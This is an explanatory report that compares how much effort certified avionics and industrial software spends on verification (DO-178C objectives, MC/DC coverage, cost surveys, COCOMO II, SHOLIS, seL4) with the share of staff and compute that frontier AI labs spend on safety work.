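# Verification spending in certified software and safety spending at frontier AI labs

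## What verification means in certified software and what safety work means at an AI lab

Verification means checking, by review, analysis and testing, that software meets its stated requirements. Most software companies decide for themselves how much verification to do. Makers of flight controls, railway signals and chemical-plant shutdown systems have less freedom, because an authority or independent assessor must first accept that their software, as part of the system that contains it, meets a safety standard. Software accepted in this way is called certified software.

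Engineers often estimate that verification takes half or more of the effort on certified aviation software. The public figures for safety work at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly single-digit percentages of staff or research computing power. The aviation figure covers checking a design against written requirements, while the AI figures cover a mixture of testing, product safeguards and open-ended research, so how much the comparison shows depends on what the work in each field involves. People who want stricter rules for AI use the comparison to argue that the labs spend far too little. Aviation is a natural choice for them because its software can kill people who had no say in its design, and the industry has decades of practice in checking it.

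### One aircraft function, from hazard to acceptance

Aviation authorities recognise DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is acceptable. The standard grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect). In a simplified, invented example, software controls when a jet engine's thrust reverser can open. The reverser turns the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it opens in flight, the pilots may lose control.

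Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the ways the function can fail and judge how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. According to a report for NASA by the research institute SRI, US rules class a failure as catastrophic if it could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of that type, and no single fault may cause it. A thrust reverser that opens in flight fits the definition, so the software gets Level A.

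Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a relay or a valve from component data. Software fails through design errors, and no agreed method exists for calculating how often those errors will cause a failure, according to *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. The software level therefore sets how rigorously the developer must work and what evidence it must produce, and nobody measures the one-in-a-billion figure on the software itself.

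The developer then writes five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management (control of versions and changes) and quality assurance. The authority reviews them, and if the developer later wants to change the verification methods, it must negotiate with the authority again.

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) lays out the chain of documents that development follows. The software team receives a system requirement that the reverser must not open in flight. The team then derives a high-level requirement that the software must permit opening only when the left or the right main landing gear carries weight and the pilot has pulled the reverse lever. Low-level requirements add the detail a programmer needs, such as which sensor signals to read and what to do when one is invalid. Programmers write source code from these,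 a compiler translates it into executable object code, and the team loads the result into the aircraft's computer. The team must be able to trace each requirement to code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

The authority typically reviews a project at four points: planning, development, verification and the final certification evidence. It generally does not let the project move on until it has passed the current review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts alternatives to DO-178C, but under its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

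### Reviews, tests, coverage and independence

Verification accompanies every step of that chain. Reviewers begin with the high-level requirements, for which DO-178C has seven objectives at Level A: the requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards and trace to the system requirements, and their algorithms must be accurate. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes how one project's developers kept these objectives as a checklist in a traceability tool, with supporting files and a percentage recorded for each. Reviewers then check the design and the code in a similar way. Where a test would be inconclusive or too expensive, engineers use analysis, for instance to find the longest time a task can take to run.

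Testers use the requirements to work out what the software should do with normal and abnormal inputs, then test whether it does. Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that some code serves no requirement. The developer should remove such code, but *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that the developer may instead show that it never reaches the executable program and cannot end up in a later release.

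The level determines how strict the coverage must be. In the reverser example, let A mean that the left gear carries weight, B that the right gear does, and C that the pilot has pulled the lever. The code lets the reverser open if (A or B) and C.

Level C requires statement coverage, which means every statement must run at least once. One test that permits opening is enough for that line. Level B adds decision coverage, so the whole expression must come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* uses the same pair for this expression. If the programmer typed "(A or B) or C" by mistake, both tests would still pass, and the aircraft would leave the factory with a reverser that opens in mid-air when somebody pulls the lever.

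Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests do it here:

| Test | A: left gear loaded | B: right gear loaded | C: lever pulled | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | open |
| 2 | false | false | true | stay shut |
| 3 | false | true | true | open |
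| 4 | true | false | false | stay shut |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes each time. Test 2 exposes the typing error, because the faulty code opens the reverser with both wheels off the ground. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The saving is much larger with six conditions, which need seven tests instead of 64, according to LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from another tool vendor. Finding the right seven is harder than it sounds, and Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* for people who have to do it. At Level A, the developer must also check any instructions added by the compiler that don't correspond to a line of source code.

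Verification also involves independence, because one engineer who misreads a requirement may build the misreading into both the design and its test. The rule does not require a separate company. Pothon notes that when the team tests object code against low-level requirements, the same engineer may write both the requirements and the code if a colleague writes the tests, or both the requirements and the tests if a colleague writes the code.

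### How many objectives concern verification

Annex A of DO-178C is the authoritative list of objectives. Free web pages give different totals, likely in part because figures from the previous edition, DO-178B, still circulate. For DO-178B, SRI gives 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for Levels A to D. For DO-178C, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives 71, 69, 62 and 26, and Rapita Systems counts 43 of the 71 as verification.

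The verification counts for the lower levels follow from Holloway and Graydon (2018), *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA that goes through the annex objective by objective. Level B lacks two Level A objectives: MC/DC and the check on compiler-added code. Level C lacks seven more: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability, and decision coverage. Level D keeps three objectives on the high-level requirements, five on the integrated program, and one on test coverage of requirements.

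| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which verification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 43 | 61% |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 41 | 59% |
| C | major | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| D | minor | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| E | none | 0 | 0 | – |

The 61% is a share of objectives, not of cost, so it does not confirm that verification takes more than half the effort. MC/DC is one objective, and it applies to every decision in the program, perhaps thousands of them. Another is that the requirements follow the project's own writing standard, which a reviewer might check in an afternoon. The 28 objectives outside verification include quality assurance and configuration management, which some cost studies will count as part of certification and others will not.

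Counts of the objectives that require independence are even less reliable. Holloway and Graydon list 13 such verification objectives at Level B, while a Rapita Systems table lists 21 objectives, probably because it includes those for quality assurance and for dealings with the certification authority.

DO-178C verification shows that software meets its requirements, but the standard relies on a separate safety process to get those requirements right. Software could meet all 71 objectives and pass every test even if its requirements left out something essential, such as the landing gear. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the standard's implicit argument, and in many places they found no stated reason why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough. The standard therefore rests partly on the judgement of the people who wrote it.

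### IEC 61508

Outside aviation, IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Standards for process plants, railways and cars derive from it. IEC 61508 grades each safety function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high, by how much it must reduce risk. The grades are called safety integrity levels (SIL). A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand must fail on fewer than one in ten demands, and each further level divides that limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

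Those probabilities apply to the complete function, including hardware. For software, IEC 61508 relies on methods instead, as DO-178C does, but it lists techniques in tables and grades them as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level. MC/DC becomes highly recommended only at SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify the choice to an assessor. The assessor must be more independent of the project at higher levels, ranging from an independent person to an independent organisation.

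### What AI labs do under the name of safety

AI labs have no comparable standard for what counts as safety work. The term broadly covers research, testing and monitoring meant to stop AI models causing serious harm, but each published figure uses its own definition. Six kinds of activity make up most of this work.

Dangerous-capability tests are the most formal. Testers give a model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a faulty biology protocol, and compare its scores with thresholds in the lab's own safety policy. These tests are closer to aviation's hazard assessment than to verification, although they have test cases, scores and a pass mark. A high score means that misuse or malfunction could do more damage, not that the model has failed to meet a requirement. The lab should respond with stronger safeguards, much as a catastrophic failure condition leads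 to Level A.

In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a system break its rules. This resembles robustness testing, but a major difference is that an avionics tester can report the percentage of decisions covered, while a red team that finds nothing in a thousand attempts has no accepted way to state how much of the space it has searched. The resemblance to verification is strongest when a lab has written down how its model should behave and reruns a fixed set of tests on every new version.

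Misuse filters screen users' requests and the model's answers to block content such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Agent monitoring covers models that carry out long tasks with software tools. A second model or a human reviewer reads the record of the model's actions and stops or flags suspicious ones. Filters and monitors are safety functions that run while the product is in use, like the pressure shut-off in a chemical plant, and neither is verification. An industrial firm would book the cost of building such a device as development, and only the cost of checking it as verification.

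Alignment research seeks ways to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Part of it ends up in the product, since the same training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions. Much of the rest seeks new methods, such as ways for people to supervise a model that knows more than they do. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model to explain why it produces a given output. If it matures, it could supply the kind of analysis that avionics engineers use where testing is inconclusive. For now, most interpretability work is on developing the tools and methods for such analysis. Universities, government laboratories and tool vendors did much of the comparable research for certified software, and those hours do not appear in any one aircraft's verification budget.

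Some of the aviation routine would transfer easily. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a developer can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority for a machine-learning component at any software level, because those objectives hardly depend on the technology. Verification objectives do depend on it, because they assume there are low-level requirements to check the code against, and the learned numbers in a neural network have none.

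### Five denominators

Every percentage in this comparison also depends on what it is a percentage of. Five wholes recur in the evidence:

- **Software effort** is the working time, or its cost, that a project puts into software from requirements to acceptance. It leaves out the airframe, the electronics and flight testing. The verification share is verification effort divided by this total.
- **Total staff** is everyone a lab employs, including sales, legal and operations, ideally in full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work).
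- **Research staff** is the people who develop models and methods. Sources differ on whether engineers belong in it.
- **R&D compute** is the computing power a lab uses to develop models, as opposed to serving customers.
- **Total spending** is all of a lab's costs, from salaries to chips, data centres and the running of the product.

The choice of denominator can change a figure severalfold. If a lab has 2,000 employees, including 500 researchers, and 60 of those researchers work on safety, then safety staff make up 3% of employees and 12% of researchers. If the 60 mostly read transcripts and write tests while their colleagues train large models, the safety share of R&D compute could be well under either number. Similarly, if verification takes half of the software effort on a new aircraft and software accounts for a tenth of the programme's cost, verification is 5% of the whole programme,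 a single-digit percentage like those of the AI labs.

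## Surveys and practitioner estimates of what certification costs

People use two percentages for the cost of certification and often don't say which one they mean. One is the share of software effort spent on verification. The other is the certification premium, which is how much more a certified project costs than the same software built without certification.

Suppose a piece of software costs 100 units to build without certification, including 30 for verification. Certification adds 40 units, all for verification. The total cost is then 140 units, including 70 for verification, so the certification premium is 40/100, or 40%, and the verification share is 70/140, or 50%. An engineer who says "40%" and another who says "half" may be describing the same project. The 50% also includes the 30 units the company would have spent on verification anyway.

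The verification share is lower if part of the premium pays for plans, records and dealings with the authority. If only 20 of the extra 40 units go to verification, the share is 50/140, or 36%. In general, the share after certification is (*v* + *fp*)/(1 + *p*), where *v* is the share before certification, *p* is the premium, and *f* is the fraction of the premium that goes to verification. Published estimates rarely give *v* or *f*, so readers can't reliably calculate the share from the premium.

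### Hilderman's premium and the steps between levels

Vance Hilderman's white paper *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* gives an often-repeated estimate of the certification premium. It puts the increase at 20 to 40% for the older DO-178B, and at 25 to 40% of initial software engineering costs for DO-178C. Hilderman wrote the paper to persuade companies that DO-178C is worth its cost, and his company, AFuzion, sells training and consulting on the standard.

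The 20 to 40% range refers to different costs in different texts. In the white paper it is simply "costs". Hilderman's one-page workshop paper, *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014), applies it to "software certification costs". AFuzion's web page about drones, *UAV's*, applies it to initial avionics development costs, which would normally include hardware. If certification work takes 10 units of a 100-unit project, a 40% rise in certification costs adds 4 units, while a 40% rise in total costs adds 40. In an earlier article in Military Embedded Systems, *DO-178B and DO-254*, Hilderman gave 10 to 40% for DO-178B combined with DO-254, the matching standard for electronic hardware. He called it a myth that the two standards double or triple costs.

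Hilderman bases the white paper's data on dozens of gap analyses, each lasting two to four weeks. In a gap analysis, a consultant compares a company's practices with the standard and lists what is missing. Companies usually commission one before they do the work, so the numbers are closer to forecasts than to records of money spent.

AFuzion also publishes the cost steps between software levels, which it attributes to its work on more than 20 drone projects. Multiplying the steps gives the premium at each level:

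| Software level | AFuzion's step | Cost if Level E costs 100 | Premium over Level E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | baseline | 100 | – |
| D | 15% above E | 115 | 15% |
| C | 35% above D | 155 | 55% |
| B | 10% above C | 171 | 71% |
| A | 5% above B | 179 | 79% |

None of the four certified levels has a premium between 25 and 40%. This is also true if the steps are percentages of the Level E cost and should be added instead, which gives premiums of 15, 50, 60 and 65%. A mixture of Level D and Level C projects could average within the range, but Hilderman does not describe his figure as such an average. His steps imply a premium for flight controls and other Level A software well above the one people quote.

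The large step from D to C is plausible because the number of verification objectives nearly quadruples. Hilderman argues that the step from C to B is small because the tests required at Level C already exercise 80 to 90% or more of the branches in the code. For the step from B to A, he argues that the extra reliability has to come from duplicated hardware, which the software budget does not cover.

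Other vendors have given far higher estimates. According to an attendee's notes, presenters from an operating-system vendor and a testing-tool vendor said at a 2010 webinar that Level D costs 1.5 to 2 times as much as Level E, Level C up to five times as much and Level A about ten times as much. The estimates may differ partly because their baselines differ. Hilderman compares certified software with good financial or consumer software from companies that already plan, review and test. A Level E project has no objectives to meet, so it could be much sloppier, which would make certification look more expensive.

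Commercial interest could also have widened the gap between the estimates. A consultant who wants hesitant companies to adopt the standard benefits from a low premium, while a vendor of labour-saving tools benefits from a high one. These interests don't prove that anyone distorted the numbers, but 79% and roughly 900% are so far apart that neither deserves much confidence without project data.

The lower range has nevertheless spread. IBM's *DO-178C compliance*, which promotes the company's requirements-management software, puts the increase at 25 to 40% compared with projects that need no compliance. IBM footnotes the figure and does not present it as its own research. AFuzion gives the same range and is probably the source. Israel National News presented Hilderman's white paper to general readers as a "study". Readers who see the range in several places may assume that several people measured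 it.

### Lines of code per day

Some estimates use programmers' output instead of percentages. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a software-verification tool, gives 3 to 12 lines of code a day at Level A, or about $100 a line. These rates are older than DO-178C and match those in a report on certifying future communication radios by Thomas of Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) lists that report among its references. The report labels the rates "industry experience" and gives 8 to 20 lines a day at Level B, 15 to 40 at Level C and 25 to 64 at Level D. Its other cost models give less pessimistic results.

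At these rates, a line of Level A code takes five to eight times as long as a line of Level D code, but AFuzion's steps imply that it costs only 1.6 times as much. A price of $100 a line does not fit the whole range of rates either. An engineer who finishes 12 lines a day would cost a believable $1,200 a day, but one who finishes three would cost $300, too little for an American aerospace engineer once overheads are included.

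Lines per day also can't separate verification from the rest of the work. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) gives a narrower estimate, based on its authors' experience, that writing the tests against low-level requirements takes an average of two days per function. For a 30-line function, the Level A rates imply 2.5 to 10 days of work in total, so these tests alone would take 20 to 80% of the effort. The paper proposes a way to automate such tests, and a high estimate for manual testing helps its case. The estimate and the daily rates are compatible with almost any verification share.

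### Where "half or more" comes from

The claim is usually made as a loose comparison. According to Electronic Specifier (2024), a trade magazine, verification "can take as much time, effort, and resources" as planning and development combined. The word "can" limits this to some projects, so it isn't an estimate for the average one. Even for those projects, verification is half of the total only if the total excludes quality assurance, configuration management and dealings with the certification authority.

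Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* comes closer to a company's actual costs. It reports that Rockwell Collins's certification costs had exceeded its product development costs for the first time, because of hurdles to approval in several countries and more integrated, connected cockpits. The comparison covers whole products, and certification costs include much besides software verification.

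The idea that testing takes close to half of the effort is older than DO-178. In October 1974, people from industry, universities and government met at a US Air Force workshop on software costs. They estimated that testing made up 40% of the total cost of "man-rated" software, on which lives depend, and 15% for other software. Their notes cite no source data for these estimates. Verification of man-rated software could have reached half of the total cost if reviews and analysis were counted separately from testing. If all the extra money went on testing, raising its share from 15% to 40% would increase the total cost by 42%. That is close to the top of Hilderman's range, but the agreement is weak evidence because both numbers began as opinions.

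Some measurements did exist at the time. Basili and Zelkowitz (1979), who studied software development at NASA's Goddard centre, noted that most data on software effort came from very large projects, such as IBM's mainframe operating system OS/360, the SAGE air-defence network, and the Gemini and Saturn space programmes. None of these was a civil avionics project, and all began before DO-178 existed.

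"Half or more" therefore looks like a rule of thumb that the aviation industry took from general software engineering, and it doesn't appear to be based on any measurement of certified avionics projects. The rule may still be roughly right, but testing it would require records of the effort spent on projects.

### The NASA and FAA survey

The best independent evidence of what practitioners think comes from a survey in the late 1990s. Manufacturers were complaining to the FAA that software approval took too much time and money, so the agency commissioned a team from NASA, two universities and two consultancies to investigate. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reported the results.

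The team could not draw a random sample because there was no public list of people who worked with DO-178B. It found companies through workshop attendance lists, membership lists of the body that publishes the standard, and lists from FAA offices. Each company then registered as many qualified employees as it liked. Of the 416 people registered, from more than 70 US companies, 300 returned the floppy-disk questionnaire, and 292 of the replies were usable. About three quarters of the respondents worked for suppliers of airborne equipment, and roughly 72% dealt regularly with Level A or Level B software.

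Survey respondents rated the cost of DO-178B's requirement for each of five activities as negligible, small, substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also estimated how much of each activity their companies would do if DO-178B did not require it. Only people with relevant experience answered the questions on MC/DC and on tool qualification, the process of showing that a software tool is reliable enough for its results to count.

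| Activity | Cost negligible or small | Cost substantial | Cost nearly prohibitive | Would do the same or almost as much anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 43.5% | 47% | 1% | 58.5% |
| MC/DC | 17% | 67.5% | 7% | 24% |
| Traceability | – | 55% | – | 66% |
| Quality assurance | 58% | 32% | – | 73% |
| Tool qualification | 60% | 36% | 4% | under 37% |

The findings include neither a cost premium nor verification's share of the budget. "Substantial" might mean 5% of the budget to one engineer and 30% to another. The ranking of activities is more useful because respondents judged all five on the same scale, and MC/DC was clearly the most expensive. This ranking is hard to reconcile with AFuzion's estimate that going from Level B to Level A adds 5%, since MC/DC is most of what Level A adds to software verification. Both can be right only if many engineers consider an extra 5% substantial.

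The last column bears more directly on whether regulation explains the spending. Most respondents thought that their companies would keep independence, traceability and quality assurance at or near current levels without the rule, but 61% expected to do substantially less MC/DC and another 10% expected to do none. There was some basis for doubting its value, since 71% of respondents had never or rarely found an error with it. However, 21 of the 116 people who had found errors said that some of those errors were safety-critical. The answers about what companies would do without the standard may be unreliable, because the question is hypothetical and engineers may not want to admit that their company would cut corners.

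Hayhurst and colleagues also found costs that have little to do with verification. Of the 39 respondents who had received inconsistent guidance from different FAA offices, 61% reported major additional costs as a result. More than half of all respondents had been required to update documents near the end of a project when the changes affected neither safety nor maintenance, and 40% believed they produced some data only to satisfy the certification process. In the worked example, all 40 extra units went to verification. These answers suggest that on real projects some of the premium pays for other work, so a 40% premium would raise the verification share less than in the example.

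The way the team found its respondents probably affected the results. Companies with complaints had more reason to attend the workshops and register their staff, which may have pushed the cost ratings up. The survey also missed companies that had left certified avionics because of the expense. People who had worked more with DO-178B attributed less cost to independence, and companies with many approvals attributed less to quality assurance. DO-178B was still fairly new, and about 71% of respondents had completed five or fewer projects under it, including almost 20% who had completed none. Newer users may therefore have reported costs that later fell.

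Another weakness is that the estimates rely on memory. Few companies build the same software both with and without certification, so engineers who estimate a premium have to imagine one of the two projects. They may also remember a late and painful test campaign better than months of routine design reviews. Even factual questions produced odd answers. Thirteen people with Level A experience said they did not perform MC/DC on either source or object code, although the standard requires it at that level. However, the survey centre removed names and employers before the team saw the answers, which gave respondents less reason to flatter the FAA.

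### Later and non-aviation surveys

A later European questionnaire, sent to 29 organisations in an aviation research project, did collect figures. Ten replied, some only in part. On average they put verification and certification, including all reviews and testing, at 40% of the total project budget. Their software was most commonly Level C. The 40% is a share of the budget, so it can't be compared directly with the 40% at the top of Hilderman's range, which is a premium. A 40% share would mean a premium of about 17% if the budgets covered only software, verification would have taken 30% without certification, and all the extra cost was verification. If the budgets included hardware, verification would take more than 40% of the software effort. Ten replies are too few to settle the matter, but these organisations were at least not selling certification advice, and their average is below half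 even with certification costs included.

There seem to be no comparable cost surveys of people who work under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, the related standard for cars. The claim that makers of industrial control software spend at least half their effort on verification is based largely on analogy with aviation.

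## Project records and cost models of verification effort

Records of hours worked could show whether verification takes half of the effort, but companies rarely publish them. One exception is a Brazilian company identified only by the pseudonym Harpia, for commercial reasons. From June 2013 to December 2017, Harpia developed Level A software for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. The project took 270,560 hours, or 1,780 person-months of 152 hours each, and produced about 170,000 lines of code.

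Harpia did not publish its hours by activity. It gave only the number of people working in each phase:

| Phase | People |
|---|---|
| Planning | 7 |
| Requirements | 12 |
| Design | 40 |
| Coding | 45 |
| Integration | 50 |
| Verification | 55 |

Verification had the largest team, with 55 people. That was 26% of the sum of all the teams, and verification and integration together made up 50%. These percentages are poor measures of effort because they ignore how long each phase lasted, and ten people working for two years do as much work as 40 people working for six months. Engineers probably also reviewed requirements, designs and code before the verification phase began. For that phase alone to reach half of the total effort, all 55 people would have had to work on it for 16 of the project's 54 months. That is plausible, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

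The total is still a useful check on the practitioners' estimates. It works out to about five lines of code per eight-hour day, within the 3 to 12 lines that Rockwell Collins gave for Level A. However, an American supplier wrote the low-level software, and the hours may not include its staff. If the hours exclude them but the 170,000 lines include the supplier's code, the true rate was lower.

### How COCOMO II prices reliability

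Harpia had forecast its effort with COCOMO II, a widely used cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000. The model multiplies a constant, the size of the software raised to a power, and a set of cost multipliers:

effort = 2.94 × size^*E* × (multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …)

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. The exponent *E* depends on five ratings, including how familiar the work is and how well the team works together. Harpia's exponent was 1.11, so doubling the size would multiply the effort by 2.16. The 17 multipliers cover factors such as product complexity, programmer ability and tool quality, and each is 1.00 for an ordinary project.

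One multiplier covers required reliability. Its top rating, "very high", has a value of 1.26 and is for software whose failure could endanger lives. For a project of 100,000 lines with Harpia's exponent and every multiplier at 1.00, the model predicts about 490 person-months. Raising only the reliability rating to "very high" adds about 127 person-months, for a total of about 617.

That 26% is a premium, near the bottom of Hilderman's range of 25 to 40%. In COCOMO II's standard breakdown by phase, integration and testing take 31% of the effort on design, coding and testing. If all the extra effort went to verification, the verification share would rise to (31 + 26)/126, or 45%. The model does not support that assumption, because the multiplier scales the whole project without showing where the extra work falls.

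The multiplier of 1.26 may well be too low for certified software. The same top rating could apply to Level A flight control software and to much less critical software that might still injure someone. None of the 17 multipliers specifically accounts for structural coverage, independent testers or reviews of test results. The Center for Software Engineering at the University of Southern California, which leads the work on COCOMO, lists the FAA, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Lockheed among its supporters, but also the investment firm Fidelity. If the data came from a similar mix of organisations, the multiplier partly reflects projects on which no authority demanded evidence.

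Harpia's engineers expected 140,000 lines of code and a combined multiplier of 1.77, so COCOMO II forecast 1,257 person-months. The project took 42% more. One possible explanation is that COCOMO II leaves out much of the work that DO-178C requires.

However, correcting the size removes more than half of the overrun. With the actual 170,000 lines, the same formula predicts about 1,560 person-months, and the real effort was 14% higher. Harpia had also planned to finish in 85% of the normal time. COCOMO II has a multiplier of 1.14 for such a tight schedule, but Harpia left it out of the effort forecast. Including it gives 1,778 person-months, compared with the 1,780 recorded.

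The match is partly luck. The project took 54 months instead of the planned 31, so its schedule was not really compressed, and the engineers chose all the ratings by judgement. They also rated the need for documents as "very high" because Level A requires so many. That added a multiplier of 1.23, which together with the reliability multiplier raised the forecast by 55%. The reliability multiplier alone may therefore understate the effort of certified work, but Harpia's case is weak evidence that the full model does.

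### A naval system with effort recorded by activity

A much better breakdown exists for SHOLIS, a system that helps British naval crews operate helicopters from ships. It raises an alarm when sensor readings exceed the limits for taking off or landing. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that the critical parts had to meet SIL 4, because a failure could lead to the loss of an aircraft, and that the developers built the rest to roughly SIL 3. These levels come from British defence standards of the 1990s, not from IEC 61508, although both schemes have four levels with SIL 4 at the top.

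Praxis Critical Systems, a British software company, spent 19 person-years on the application software, which has 133,000 lines. Only about 27,000 of those are program code. The rest are blank lines, comments and annotations for checking tools. Counting only the code, Praxis produced about six lines per person per working day, close to Harpia's five.

The project was unusual because its engineers used mathematical proof as well as tests. They wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and used about 150 proofs to check that it was consistent and met key safety properties. They then proved about 9,000 small statements about the code. Some showed that the code met the specification, and others showed that it could never fail through errors such as dividing by zero. Software proved about three quarters of these statements automatically.

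An earlier paper on the project, *The Value of Verification* by King and others, shows how much effort each activity took and how many of the recorded faults it uncovered:

| Activity | Effort | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5% | 3.5% |
| Proofs about the specification | 2.5% | 16% |
| High-level design | 2% | 1.5% |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| Unit tests | 25% | 16% |
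| Integration tests | 1% | 1% |
| Proofs about the code | 4% | 5.5% |
| System validation tests | 9.5% | 21.5% |
| Acceptance tests | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | 32% | 8% |

The proofs and formal tests add up to 43.5% of the effort. The independent verification team's non-testing work, which is in the "other" row, adds 4%, for a total verification share of 47.5%. The true share is probably a little higher, because the coding row also includes the programmers' informal tests.

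Most of the remaining "other" effort was management and planning, at 20% of the total. Safety engineering took 7% and staff familiarisation 1%. Managers support both developers and testers, so it is reasonable to leave out their time when comparing the two. Without management and familiarisation, the verification share rises from 47.5% to 60%. This choice may explain some of the disagreement among practitioners over whether verification takes more or less than half of a project's effort.

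Unit tests and proofs about the specification each found 16% of the faults, but the unit tests took ten times as much effort. A team that replaced some unit tests with proofs might devote a smaller share of its effort to verification and still find more faults, so a high share doesn't reliably indicate high quality.

Praxis sold the tools used for the code proofs and employed three of the journal paper's four authors, so they had an interest in showing that proof was worthwhile. They also had not analysed how severe the faults were. These problems affect the comparison between proof and testing more than the verification total, which depends only on the recorded effort. The total's main weakness is that it covers one fairly small project from the 1990s.

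Comparable breakdowns are hard to find for railway, nuclear and space projects, and for projects certified under IEC 61508. SHOLIS is the closest substitute for data on industrial control software because its standards, like IEC 61508, required more rigorous methods at higher safety integrity levels. But it was a SIL 4 project with an unusual amount of proof, so it can't show what a typical maker of industrial controllers spends.

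### What Airbus and Dassault have published

In *Formalise to automate* (2018), Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues wrote that verification accounted for about 70% of development costs and that its share was growing steadily. This is the highest figure from an aircraft manufacturer's own staff. It appears in a discussion of Airbus's cockpit software, which includes fly-by-wire, warning, communication and maintenance systems, with levels from A to E.

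Their account of the company's older process makes it believable that verification took a high share of the effort. Designers wrote the low-level requirements in pseudo-code, a mixture of ordinary language and programming notation. Testers reinterpreted these requirements by hand to work out what each function should return, and colleagues then reviewed both the tests and the reinterpretation. At Level A, engineers checked almost every document several times. The software grew exponentially while the methods changed much more slowly.

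The paper gives no breakdown of the 70%, so readers can't tell whether it includes quality assurance or how it counts management. The figure is also a share of costs, which might include test equipment as well as working time. The paper describes a new process with which Airbus hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, and high verification costs help to justify that investment. Even so, several of its authors worked at Airbus and were better placed to know the company's costs than a consultant or a tool vendor.

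Other publications by the manufacturers' staff are less precise. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) calls verification the heaviest task in developing avionics software, but the heaviest task could still take less than half of the effort.

Moy and Ledinot write in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities, which would make verification 88% of development spending. Their source is a NASA call for research proposals, and "up to" suggests an extreme case, so the figure is weak evidence of what a normal project spends.

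Moy and Ledinot give more detail on how verification effort builds up over a product's life. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350 aircraft. The proofs took less effort overall, particularly because engineers could easily repeat them after a change, but the paper does not quantify the saving. At Dassault, engineers working on Falcon business jets spent about a person-month per release showing by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the assumptions built into the flight-control software. An automated analysis also took about a person-month to set up, but they could then rerun it until somebody substantially changed the algorithms, which saved about a person-month on each release after the first.

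Repeated releases could also explain why some estimates of the verification share are higher than others. A small change to the code may take little programming but require repeating a large part of the original checks. A company that counts all work over 20 years of updates could therefore report a higher share than one that counts only the first release.

### The proof of the seL4 kernel

The most extreme recorded case of verification effort is seL4, an operating-system kernel from a research group in Sydney. A kernel is the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and hardware. Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that its C code always behaves as its specification requires took about 20 person-years, or 90% of the combined effort.

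About nine of those 20 person-years went into proof tools, libraries and methods that later projects could reuse. Excluding that work, the proof took 11 person-years and its share of the effort falls to 83%. The team, which wanted others to adopt its methods, forecast that a similar kernel would need six person-years of proof and two of development, which would lower the share to 75%.

The group, Trustworthy Systems, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including documentation. It verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof left out 600 lines of assembly language and the code that starts the kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled program and to the rules that control access to data (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

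Student projects and work on a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, and verification then uncovered another 144. Design changes still required a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on.

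seL4 was a research project and not a DO-178C certification. No aviation authority reviewed its plans, and the team did not have to meet objectives for coverage or independence. Its 90% therefore shouldn't be used as evidence of what aircraft makers spend. It shows how far the share can rise when a team wants a mathematical guarantee for nearly all of a complicated program.

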